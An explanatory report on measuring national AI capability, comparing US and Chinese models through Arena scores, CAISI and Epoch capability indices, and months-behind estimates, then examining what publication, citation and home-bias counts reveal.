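# How well publication counts and data volume measure national AI capability

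## What is national AI capability, and how is it tested directly?

National AI capability is a country's ability to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, research institutes and newspapers compare countries on it, the United States and China above all. For years they have mostly counted the AI papers a country's researchers publish, the researchers themselves, the data its people generate and the specialised chips its companies own. Each of these counts is an indicator, a countable quantity that stands for something harder to measure. Since around 2023, testers have been able to compare countries more directly by giving an American and a Chinese model identical work and comparing the results. They can do this because the leading companies in both countries now make the same kind of product, a general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks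 on a computer.

The word "capability" covers several things, and a country's standing often differs between them. It can mean the quality of the best model a country's organisations can build, or depth, which is how many of its laboratories (the companies and institutes that train models) can build something near that level. It can also mean diffusion, which is how widely people and firms use AI, whoever made it. A country with no laboratory of its own can do very well on diffusion. On a scale kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, four American companies (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta) had a model between 155 and 159 in May 2026, and three Chinese ones (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) had a model between 150 and 152. The United States was ahead on its best model, but the two countries were much more alike in depth, as each had several companies within a few points of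 the national leader.

Here national AI capability means the performance of the best AI models that organisations based in a country can build, and an indicator is good to the extent that it tracks this performance. Most claims about an AI race concern this peak, and direct tests measure it better than they measure depth or diffusion. The definition also needs a rule for assigning models to countries. An earlier Epoch AI table, covering models up to December 2025, listed Google DeepMind's Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom, where the laboratory has its head office. By May 2026 Epoch listed them under the United States alone. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in the earlier table, 154 against 152 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so under the older rule the strongest model counted as partly British.

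Papers, people, data and chips are inputs to building models, while the tested performance of a finished model is an outcome. (A paper is the output of research, but here it counts as an input.) Strong inputs don't always lead to strong outcomes, because a laboratory may waste what it has, or have plenty of one input and too little of another. Outcome tests are also limited, since they cover only what their designers thought to ask and only the models that testers can get hold of. Counts of "notable models", meaning models that Epoch AI lists as important, fall between inputs and outcomes because they record that a model exists without testing it against its rivals.

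### Arena scores and the 2.7% gap

The best-known direct comparison is a vote. On Arena, a public website, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. From many such votes the site computes a score for each model on the Elo scale, the kind that chess federations use for players. Only the difference between two scores matters. If model A's score exceeds model B's by d points, the probability that a voter prefers A's answer is

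P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one.

In March 2026 the best American model had a score of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464. With a 39-point gap, voters shown answers from both models would prefer the American one about 56% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56).

Many reports described this result as a gap of 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. That percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary, as it is in Celsius. Arena could add 1,000 points to every score without changing any predicted vote, but the gap would fall to 1.6% (39 divided by 2,464). Subtracting 1,000 instead would raise it to 8.4%.

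The 56% is a near-tie on Arena, but it is only weak evidence that the two countries' models can do nearly the same things, because voters can reward only the differences they notice. If both models handle an everyday request well, the vote comes down to taste or chance, so a model that would solve far more hard problems may still win little more than half the time.

### From test scores to months behind

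Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with checkable answers, come closer to measuring ability. Their results are hard to combine because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US government that tests American and Chinese models, combines them using item response theory, a method from school testing. In the version that CAISI (2026) describes, each model has an ability and each question has a difficulty. The chance that a model solves a question follows the Arena formula, with d now equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which questions.

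In CAISI's May 2026 fit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, scored 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Arena's points convert to odds in the same way, but they measure the odds of winning a vote rather than of solving a task.

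Epoch AI's scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the fit estimates two numbers for each benchmark. One is its difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The other is its slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The predicted result is

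score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The slope is included because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones much more clearly than others. CAISI's simpler version assumes that every question separates them equally well. Epoch sets its scale by convention, with GPT-5 at 150, so a percentage difference in ECI would be as meaningless as one in Arena scores.

Lags in months are calculated from release dates, since neither scale measures time. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6. The first American model to score at least that high was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, with 153.5. By this method, Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. This estimate is only modestly precise, because Epoch's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average eight-point gap between the best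 downloadable models and the best closed ones in early 2026.

Capability rises in jumps as companies release models, so a Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. Analysts can measure the lag from the American model just above it, from the one just below it, or from a date interpolated between the two. They can also fit a line through each country's successive record-holders and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, as both CAISI and scaling01 do. Fitted lines smooth out random variation in release dates, but they also hide real breaks in the trend.

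All of these methods measure the gap backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level has to be forecast, and it is usually longer. For Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July 2026, scaling01 found a backward gap of about five months on the ECI. He also projected that Chinese models would not match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward gap of 11 months.

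### The estimates, from 2023 to December 2026

Epoch AI's series covers the longest span. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model that led the ECI came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, by Epoch AI's count. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen itself, the model had performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

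Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) places the model's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber ability (finding and exploiting security flaws in software) near that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It does not give the gaps in months, but the release dates imply about six months overall and four in cyber. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a gap of two months at most.

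Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks and largely agreed with CAISI. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 on short tasks. On long attacks against simulated networks, it gets only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. The institute put the overall gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

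Estimates of Kimi K3's lag varied widely. It ranked third in the world at release on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, and scaling01 estimated a lag of about a month and a half. He also calculated an ECI score of 155.5 from the first benchmark results, which implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. On Epoch's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

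The joint British and American cyber tests showed a larger gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. A second test, ExploitBench, asks models to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which the American models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based only on ExploitBench.

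Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, took the lead among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In September 2026 CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. A month later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on a version of the ECI that Epoch built from cyber tests.

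Kimi K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. That day, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis had given it 55 on its Intelligence Index, above GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The Intelligence Index changes its tests from version to version, so Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the firm's Progress Index to compare models over time. He found that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored level with Claude Fable 5.1 and was 93 days behind as of 3 December.

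The newest cyber evaluation, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), found that the Chinese model matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. The institute concluded that the cyber gap had broadly held since July, while the level of cyber skill available to anyone had risen.

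### Why the figures differ

| Date | Measured by | Chinese model | Kind of test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | best at each date | general | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general, partly held-out | about 8 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general, partly held-out | about 6* |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4* |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
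| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | general (Artificial Analysis) | about 1.5 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | general (estimated ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general | about 3 |
| December 2026 | UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | cyber | about 4 to 5* |

*Worked out from release dates; the testers gave no figure in months.

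Much of the spread depends on whether developers have seen the test questions. Public benchmarks leak into training data, and developers tune their models to them. Held-out benchmarks, which the testers keep private, avoid both problems. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares eight private benchmarks with nine public ones and finds open models eight to ten months behind on the private set and four to six months behind on the public set. DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight are an extreme case of the same pattern.

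CAISI's eight-month estimate is still open to criticism because it depends heavily on a few tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. The gap came from the other three, where it trailed by 33 to 39 points. CAISI built two of these, a security benchmark and a software benchmark called PortBench. The third, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, was the only benchmark in one of CAISI's five equally weighted domains, so it carried a fifth of the weight. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on the security benchmark from only a sample of the tasks. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, and as of May CAISI had not published a detailed account of that test or of its statistical method. CAISI is also part of the government of one of the two countries being compared.

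There is a decent case for CAISI's evaluation. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Three of the six benchmarks with small gaps are mathematics tests on which both models score 96% or more, which leaves little room for a difference to show. A private test is also the obvious remedy for leaked questions, although outsiders must then trust the tester.

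The narrowing of CAISI's estimated gap from eight months in May to six in July is harder to defend. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of DeepSeek V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks used for both, and seven points higher on the eighth, the security test. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench. Some of the narrowing probably comes from the new mix of tests, so CAISI's estimates seem accurate only to within a couple of months.

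A test's choice of subjects matters as much as its secrecy. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page lists ten evaluations in version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, on which the model scored 55. They include office work, scientific coding and factual recall, but none is devoted to hacking. scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index's weight in July, and prefers to call it a measure of everyday usefulness. A laboratory that concentrates on those skills can come close to the frontier on the index while remaining far behind in other areas.

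Testers run cyber tests on the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusals do not hide ability, but a developer can also weaken the skill itself. Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks and deliberately reduced it before release, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A cyber test of that model may therefore understate what the company is able to build.

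Several of the estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which run only on their owner's servers, rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons are nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, while China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts open models three months behind in October 2025 and four in May 2026, but about seven on a September test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla's estimate that China's open models are four months behind, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, also compares open models with closed ones. Such estimates would understate China's position if a Chinese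 company kept its best model closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.6 Max.

The choice of start and end dates can change the measured lag by weeks. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September. The lag is 52 days if it ends when Moonshot began to sell access, on 23 October, and 64 days if it ends when Moonshot published the weights, on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days, though neither model had changed, because the lag of a country's best model grows by a day every day until its laboratories release something better. The leading models also keep improving. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, about 14 points above Claude Fable 5 in June.

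The largest unknown in what a country can build is the models its laboratories have built but not released. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and selected outside partners got the model on 7 April. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, on 9 June. If the February version was as good as the one Anthropic launched, which scaling01 considers uncertain, the American frontier was about three and a half months ahead of its publicly available models that spring. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and outsiders don't know how long they hold them. scaling01 argues that the wait is shorter in China because American laboratories test more thoroughly for safety, and he thinks this difference could add a month to the real gap between the two countries.

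## What does a count of AI papers measure?

Anyone can count published papers, but outsiders can't see the models a laboratory keeps private. Measuring research by counting papers and citations is called bibliometrics. An analyst picks a database of publications, decides which are about AI, assigns each to one or more countries, and adds up each country's credits. Analysts disagree at every step, by enough to change the answer.

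Counts of AI papers published in 2024 differ widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 257,890 worldwide. Digital Science, a company that sells research data, counted about 57,000. The largest count came from Nature Research Intelligence, Fudan University and the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence. China Daily gives its world total as 954,500, and Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) puts China's share at 273,900, which is more than Stanford's total for the whole world.

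### Choosing a database and defining AI

Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, while Digital Science uses its own database, Dimensions. Some of the difference between their totals comes from coverage. *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* (Murdick, Dunham and Melot, 2020) merged three databases and found 1.73 million AI papers published since 2010. Microsoft Academic Graph, which OpenAlex has since replaced, held 90% of them, Dimensions 65% and Web of Science 48%. On those proportions, moving from Dimensions to OpenAlex would raise a count by about 40%. Stanford's total is 4.5 times Digital Science's, so unless coverage has changed a great deal since 2020, most of the difference probably comes from how each defines AI.

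Stanford HAI counts AI papers only among those that OpenAlex labels as computer science. Software compares each paper's title and abstract with a list of 15,000 research topics and picks out the papers related to AI. This definition is generous within computer science, where it counted 40.9% of papers in 2024 as AI papers, but it leaves out a sociology paper that uses machine learning if OpenAlex files it under social science.

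The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, bases its definition of AI on how researchers label their own work. It trains a model on the subject tags that researchers give their papers on arXiv, an open online repository, and uses the model to recognise AI papers elsewhere. Murdick and his co-authors at CSET compared this method with a search for more than a hundred AI keywords and with a hybrid method from the publisher Elsevier. All three methods agreed on only 504,000 papers, 19% of those that at least one method picked. Agreement rose to 32% among the most-cited 1% of papers, so the methods disagreed more on less-cited papers, which make up most of any count.

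Different ways of counting AI papers can give dates years apart for when one country overtakes another. Murdick and colleagues found that China had overtaken the United States in the most-cited 1% of AI papers in 2018. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, had projected that this would happen in 2025. The two teams defined AI differently, assigned about one paper in ten to different countries, and handled ties in citation counts differently.

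Counts also depend on which languages they cover. Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers. CSET's *Counting AI Research* explains that CSET added CNKI, a major Chinese-language database, to its own collection because counts with and without it can differ. Even so, CSET's current public country totals leave out much Chinese work. Our World in Data republishes those totals in *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which notes that CSET's model works only on papers with an English title or abstract and that many Chinese journals are missing from CSET's sources. A complete count would therefore give China a bigger lead. It would be a better record of research but probably a worse guide to capability, because China's best models were behind America's throughout the period these counts cover.

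### Full and fractional counting

Analysts assign a paper to the country where its authors work, whatever their nationality, so a paper by a Chinese citizen at Stanford adds to the American total. For papers with authors in several countries, analysts commonly use one of two rules.

Suppose two researchers in the United States and one in China write a paper together. Under full counting, each country gets one credit. Under fractional counting, one credit is split equally among the three authors, so the United States gets two thirds and China gets one third.

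When two countries write joint papers only with each other and share the credit equally, full and fractional counting always put the same country first, though the gap is proportionally smaller under full counting. Papers written with other countries can reverse the order, because full counting favors countries that collaborate widely. Say country A publishes 50 papers alone and 30 with European colleagues, while country B publishes 70 alone. Full counting puts A ahead by 80 to 70. If the Europeans get half the credit for each joint paper, fractional counting puts B ahead by 70 to 65.

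Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, calls fractional counting the gold standard because growing teams inflate full counts. CSET prefers full counting because nobody can observe how much each co-author did. Fractional counting estimates a country's share of the world's research but assumes that all authors contributed equally. Full counting gives the number of papers that the country's researchers contributed to.

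The combined effect of such choices appears in three counts that all start from OpenAlex: Stanford's, Hung's, and the one on Dror Poleg's data page, *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*.

| Count | Year | Which papers count as AI | Credit for joint papers | China's papers per US paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poleg | 2025 | main topic is AI | full | about 2 |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | computer science papers with AI topics | full | 2.4 |
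| Hung | 2025 | tagged as AI or machine learning | fractional | 3.0 |

Digital Science counted 23,695 Chinese AI papers and 6,378 American ones for 2024, a ratio of 3.7. No recent count puts the United States ahead in volume, but the highest estimate of China's lead is nearly twice the lowest.

### Papers with no known country

In Stanford's count for 2024, China accounts for 17.8% of AI papers, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6%, the United States for 7.3% and the rest of the world for 17.1%. The largest group, 39.3%, has no known country because OpenAlex lacks a usable institution for the authors. Some papers omit the institution or give its name in a form the software cannot match, and some authors have published too little for the software to infer where they work.

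These shares add up to exactly 100%. Full counting would push them over 100% if they were shares of papers, so they are presumably shares of all the credits given out. Dropping the unknowns and dividing by what is left (60.75%) gives new shares:

- China: 17.76 / 60.75 = 29.2%
- Europe: 11.05 / 60.75 = 18.2%
- India: 7.55 / 60.75 = 12.4%
- United States: 7.29 / 60.75 = 12.0%

Excluding the unknowns also shows that China's share held steady between the two editions. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gave China 23.2% for 2023, more than five points above the figure for the following year. The unknowns were only 20.65% of the total in 2023, and without them China's share was 29.2% in both years. The reported share fell because the database lacked author locations for a larger part of the total in the later year.

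This recalculation assumes that the papers with no country divide among countries in the same proportions as the rest, which may not be true. If none of the unknown papers were Chinese, China's share would be 17.8%, and if all of them were, it would be 57%. The unknown papers also seem to differ from the others. In 2023 they were about a fifth of the papers but received only 7.5% of the citations, so papers with a known country averaged roughly three times as many citations. If many papers lack a country because they appeared in obscure journals or had first-time authors, countries with more of either are missing more of their papers.

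Still, 29.2% looks like a fair estimate for China because it is close to two other counts for 2024, the 29% that Yicai reports and Hung's 33.1%. Digital Science's figure of about 41% is the outlier.

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) mixes figures from the two editions. It presents 23.2% as the 2026 edition's figure for China's share of papers, but that is the 2025 edition's figure for 2023, and the correct one is 17.8%. It also gives the older edition's figure for China's share of patents, 69.7%, where the new edition has 74.2%. Its figure for China's share of citations, 20.6%, does come from the new edition. The outdated 23.2% happens to be closer than 17.8% to China's share of papers without unknowns.

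### Four changes of method and a different leader

CSET's rerun of a ranking by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, shows the combined effect these choices can have. ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their output of highly cited papers (the top 10% by citations) over five years. For 2018 to 2022, it put China ahead of the United States in machine learning and the two about level in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.

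CSET applied a similar method to the same years and made four changes:

1. It used its own merged collection of papers, where ASPI had used Web of Science alone.
2. It found relevant papers with a trained classifier, where ASPI had searched titles and abstracts for keywords.
3. It gave each country full credit for a joint paper, where ASPI had divided the credit among authors.
4. It ranked a paper's citations against others in the same subject, where ASPI had ranked them within the set of papers its keywords had found.

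The United States now led in both fields. China still led in CSET's data for AI as a whole, so which country led also depended on how finely CSET divided the subject.

CSET made all four changes at once, so its result does not show which of them mattered. Full counting plausibly contributed, because it favours the country with more foreign co-authors, but the keyword search could have contributed as much by including applied papers that a classifier would assign to other fields.

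The reversal casts less doubt on today's rankings than on those of 2022. In its 2026 update, which covers 2021 to 2025, ASPI puts China ahead in natural language processing too, and in machine learning it finds that China has more than three times the highly cited output of its nearest competitor. A change in method can easily reverse a narrow lead but is much less likely to reverse one that large. ASPI also describes the tracker in the update as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future level in a technology, not its present level.

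### Why papers and frontier models have come apart

Paper counts do not track AI capability closely. China has led in AI papers since 2018, according to Yicai's report, but its best models still trail the American ones. Europe has 50% more papers than the United States in Stanford's count, but nowhere near 50% more leading models.

One reason is that universities write most AI papers, while companies build most notable models. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of the AI papers of 2024 to academia and 11.5% to industry. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies built 87 (92%) on their own and universities built one. The 11.5% is rough. The previous edition of its report gave industry 7.1% and academia 84.9% for 2023, and academia's share can't have fallen that much in a year, so the method of sorting institutions probably changed. But even if industry's true share were twice as high, a national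 paper count would still mostly measure university research.

A count also gives every paper the same weight. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, counts the same as a paper that applies a standard image classifier to new photographs. Only a small share of the 258,000 papers relates to training frontier models, and a country could double the rest without its laboratories getting any better.

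The companies that train frontier models seem to be publishing less of what they know. Papers written only by company authors fell from 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies also write papers with academics, and Google contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024, as many as Stanford University. But joint papers by industry and academia also fell, from 35 of the top 100 in 2022 to 25 in 2023.

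Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index suggests that industry's share of top papers has fallen because many industrial laboratories publish less often or reveal less when they do. It doesn't estimate how many papers are delayed or withheld, and such a number would be hard to find because databases don't record papers that companies hold back. The falling share fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because academics could also have gained citations by becoming more numerous and citing one another.

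OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time of several of their largest models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, and only four with open-source training code. A company can also publish a paper that leaves out what a rival would need. "GPT-4 Technical Report", one of the most-cited AI papers of 2023, omits the model's size and how OpenAI assembled the training data.

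Chinese developers of open-weight models have tended to reveal more. Stanford HAI's record of training-data sizes includes recent models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, though some of the sizes may be estimates by outsiders. But it also includes two American models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, so the main difference is between open and closed developers, not between countries. Because the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, an advance in a Chinese laboratory is more likely to appear in a paper than an equal advance at OpenAI or Anthropic.

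Hung cites research by Jurowetzki and colleagues which found that American academics who specialise in deep learning, and those with the most citations, were the most likely to leave for technology companies. He argues that this partly explains why the American share of papers has fallen while American companies have stayed dominant, since OpenAlex is less likely to index the work these researchers do in industry. If he is right, the paper count falls as researchers leave universities to build models.

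Secrecy cannot explain China's lead in volume, however. Companies wrote about a quarter of American AI papers in 2024. If they had published twice as many, the American share, excluding the unknowns, would have risen from 12% to between 14% and 15%, about half of China's. The papers that companies withhold are few and matter because of their content, so adding a few thousand missing papers to the count would not make it a good guide to frontier models.

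### The case for counting papers

Digital Science makes the most confident case for paper counts. Its report on 2024, by its chief executive Daniel Hook, treats China's volume as a sign of a large and widely spread research workforce. According to Ellis (2025), in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*, China had about 30,000 active AI researchers and 156 institutions that each published more than 50 AI papers that year. Hook contrasts this spread with the clustered hubs of Western countries, and presents the DeepSeek chatbot of January 2025 as a symbol of the shift. Digital Science sells the database behind these figures, so it benefits if people consider them important, but the argument does not depend on that. AI companies need trained researchers, and doctoral students learn to do research by writing papers.

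ASPI goes further and argues that its tracker made China's advance in AI foreseeable. It calls highly cited research a leading indicator, meaning one that changes before the technology does. The timing is compatible with this, since China led in papers for several years before its models came within months of the frontier. But this is a weak test, because China leads in 69 of the 74 technologies in the 2026 update, so the tracker would have pointed to a Chinese advance in almost any field. A better test is whether other countries with many papers went on to build strong models. India published slightly more AI papers than the United States in 2024, by Stanford's count, but it is not among the seven places that Stanford lists as sources of notable models in 2025. India may still produce such models, but because the forecast gives no date, it is hard to disprove.

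Paper counts are still useful because they go back decades, much further than direct tests of models, and cover countries that have never built a frontier model. For example, Hung's series gives some evidence on whether South Korea's AI research base is growing faster than Japan's. South Korea's share rose from 1.8% to 3.0% between 2000 and 2025, while Japan's fell from 8.9% to 3.1%.

A defence of paper counts needs to show that research helps the country that publishes it more than it helps other countries. A published method is as useful to a laboratory in San Francisco as to one in Beijing, so papers give their country of origin little advantage beyond a head start. The advantage lies in having researchers who can write them, and researchers can move abroad. If a doctoral student in Beijing publishes three papers and then takes a job in California, all three still count towards China's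 total.

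## Do citations and patents correct for quality?

Paper counts count every paper equally. The usual correction is to weight papers by how often other researchers cite them, most simply by adding up the citations a country's papers receive. Stanford HAI found that Chinese papers received 20.6% of the world's AI citations in 2024, European papers 19.5% and American papers 12.6%. Dividing each region's share of citations by its share of AI papers gives a rough measure of citations per paper, where 1 is the world average. The result is 1.2 for China, 1.7 for the United States and 1.8 for Europe, so the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

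A country can still raise its citation total by publishing more papers. China had passed the United States on total citations by the 2021 edition of the AI Index, according to VentureBeat's *Annual index finds AI is industrializing but needs better metrics and testing* (2021). Europe is also well ahead of the United States in total citations, though European organisations produced two notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from American organisations.

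Citation totals also favor older papers and papers in fields where researchers cite much more. A paper from 2019, for example, has had five more years to collect citations than one from 2024. A citation percentile removes both differences by ranking each paper only against papers from the same field and year. Poleg uses a typical version in *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research*, where OpenAlex ranks each AI article against the other AI articles of its year and flags the most-cited tenth. Poleg drops flagged articles with no known country and calculates each country's share of the rest by full counting. He waits three years for citations to build up, so his series ends in 2022, with China ahead.

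Even a country's share of the most-cited 10% of papers depends partly on volume. If a country wrote 30% of the world's papers and they were exactly average, it would also have 30% of the top 10%.

### Stricter cutoffs

Which country leads in highly cited AI papers depends on the citation cutoff. In CSET's updated analysis, the United States had the larger share of the top 10% from 2010 to 2015, and China moved ahead in 2016. In an earlier CSET brief that used the top 5%, China produced half as many of these papers as the United States in 2010 and caught up only in 2019. The United States still leads on Stanford HAI's annual list of the 100 most-cited AI papers, which for 2024 covers the top 0.04%.

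| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

Murdick and colleagues, also at CSET, found that China passed the United States in the top 1% in 2018, a year before the two countries drew level in the top 5%. This order is odd because China would be expected to pass later at a stricter cutoff. The likely reason is that the two teams selected AI papers in different ways.

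The American lead in the top 100 is fragile. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately from mainland China and credits it with 15 of the 2024 papers. Some papers may have authors in both places, so the two together have between 41 and 56, compared with 46 for the United States. Counts from a list this short also vary widely from year to year (Australia had two papers in 2023 and 14 in 2024), and the list can change as citations accumulate.

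For countries other than the top two, the list of top-100 papers is a poor guide to who builds models. Australia has 14 papers on it, just behind Hong Kong, but isn't on Stanford HAI's list of places that produced notable models in 2025. South Korea produced five notable models, the third-highest number, but isn't among the ten places in Stanford HAI's chart of top-100 papers.

Conference acceptances provide a check that does not depend on later citations, because reviewers choose the papers before anyone can cite the published version. The earlier CSET brief found that China's share of papers at 13 top AI conferences rose from 13% in 2010 to 31% in 2019, while the American share fell from 55% to 51%. The United States therefore still had a large lead at the conferences in 2019, the year China caught up with it in the top 5% of papers by citations.

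The same brief found that China had a disproportionate share of the top papers on computer vision and on AI for surveillance and industry, while the United States had a disproportionate share of those on transformers, deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and error), and AI ethics and safety. Frontier language models grew mostly out of the second group. Two countries with equal numbers of highly cited papers in 2019 were therefore not equally prepared to build those models.

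### Home bias

Researchers tend to cite work from their own country more than its share would predict. *Paper tiger* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured this home bias across the sciences. It used 3.75 million articles published from 2000 to 2021 in 461 leading English-language journals and 202 million citations to them, counting both fractionally. Chinese articles received 57.2% of their citations from China, and American articles received 37.1% of theirs from the United States.

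Those shares overstate the bias, because a country with many researchers will supply many citations even if nobody has a preference. If nationality made no difference, China would supply the same share of the citations to Chinese papers as it does of the world's publications. Qiu and colleagues therefore define

home bias = (share of a country's citations that come from home) − (the country's share of the world's papers)

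China's bias is 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3 points, and the United States' is 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9 points. Iran and India have the largest biases after China, at 23.2 points each. China's bias was 28.5 points for articles published in 2000, has grown since, and is the largest of any country's in 18 of the 20 fields. Controlling for distance and language does not shrink China's bias.

To correct a country's total, Qiu and colleagues scale its home citations down to the number expected without bias and leave its foreign citations alone. The algebra reduces to a simple rule:

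adjusted citations = raw citations × (1 − home bias)

China's citations fall from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and America's fall from 81 million to about 68 million. China drops from second place to fourth, behind the United Kingdom and Germany, and the United States stays first.

This ranking does not apply directly to AI. It covers only journals, while AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. It also combines two decades of data, during which China's share of articles in the leading computer science journals rose from 2.4% to 42.5%.

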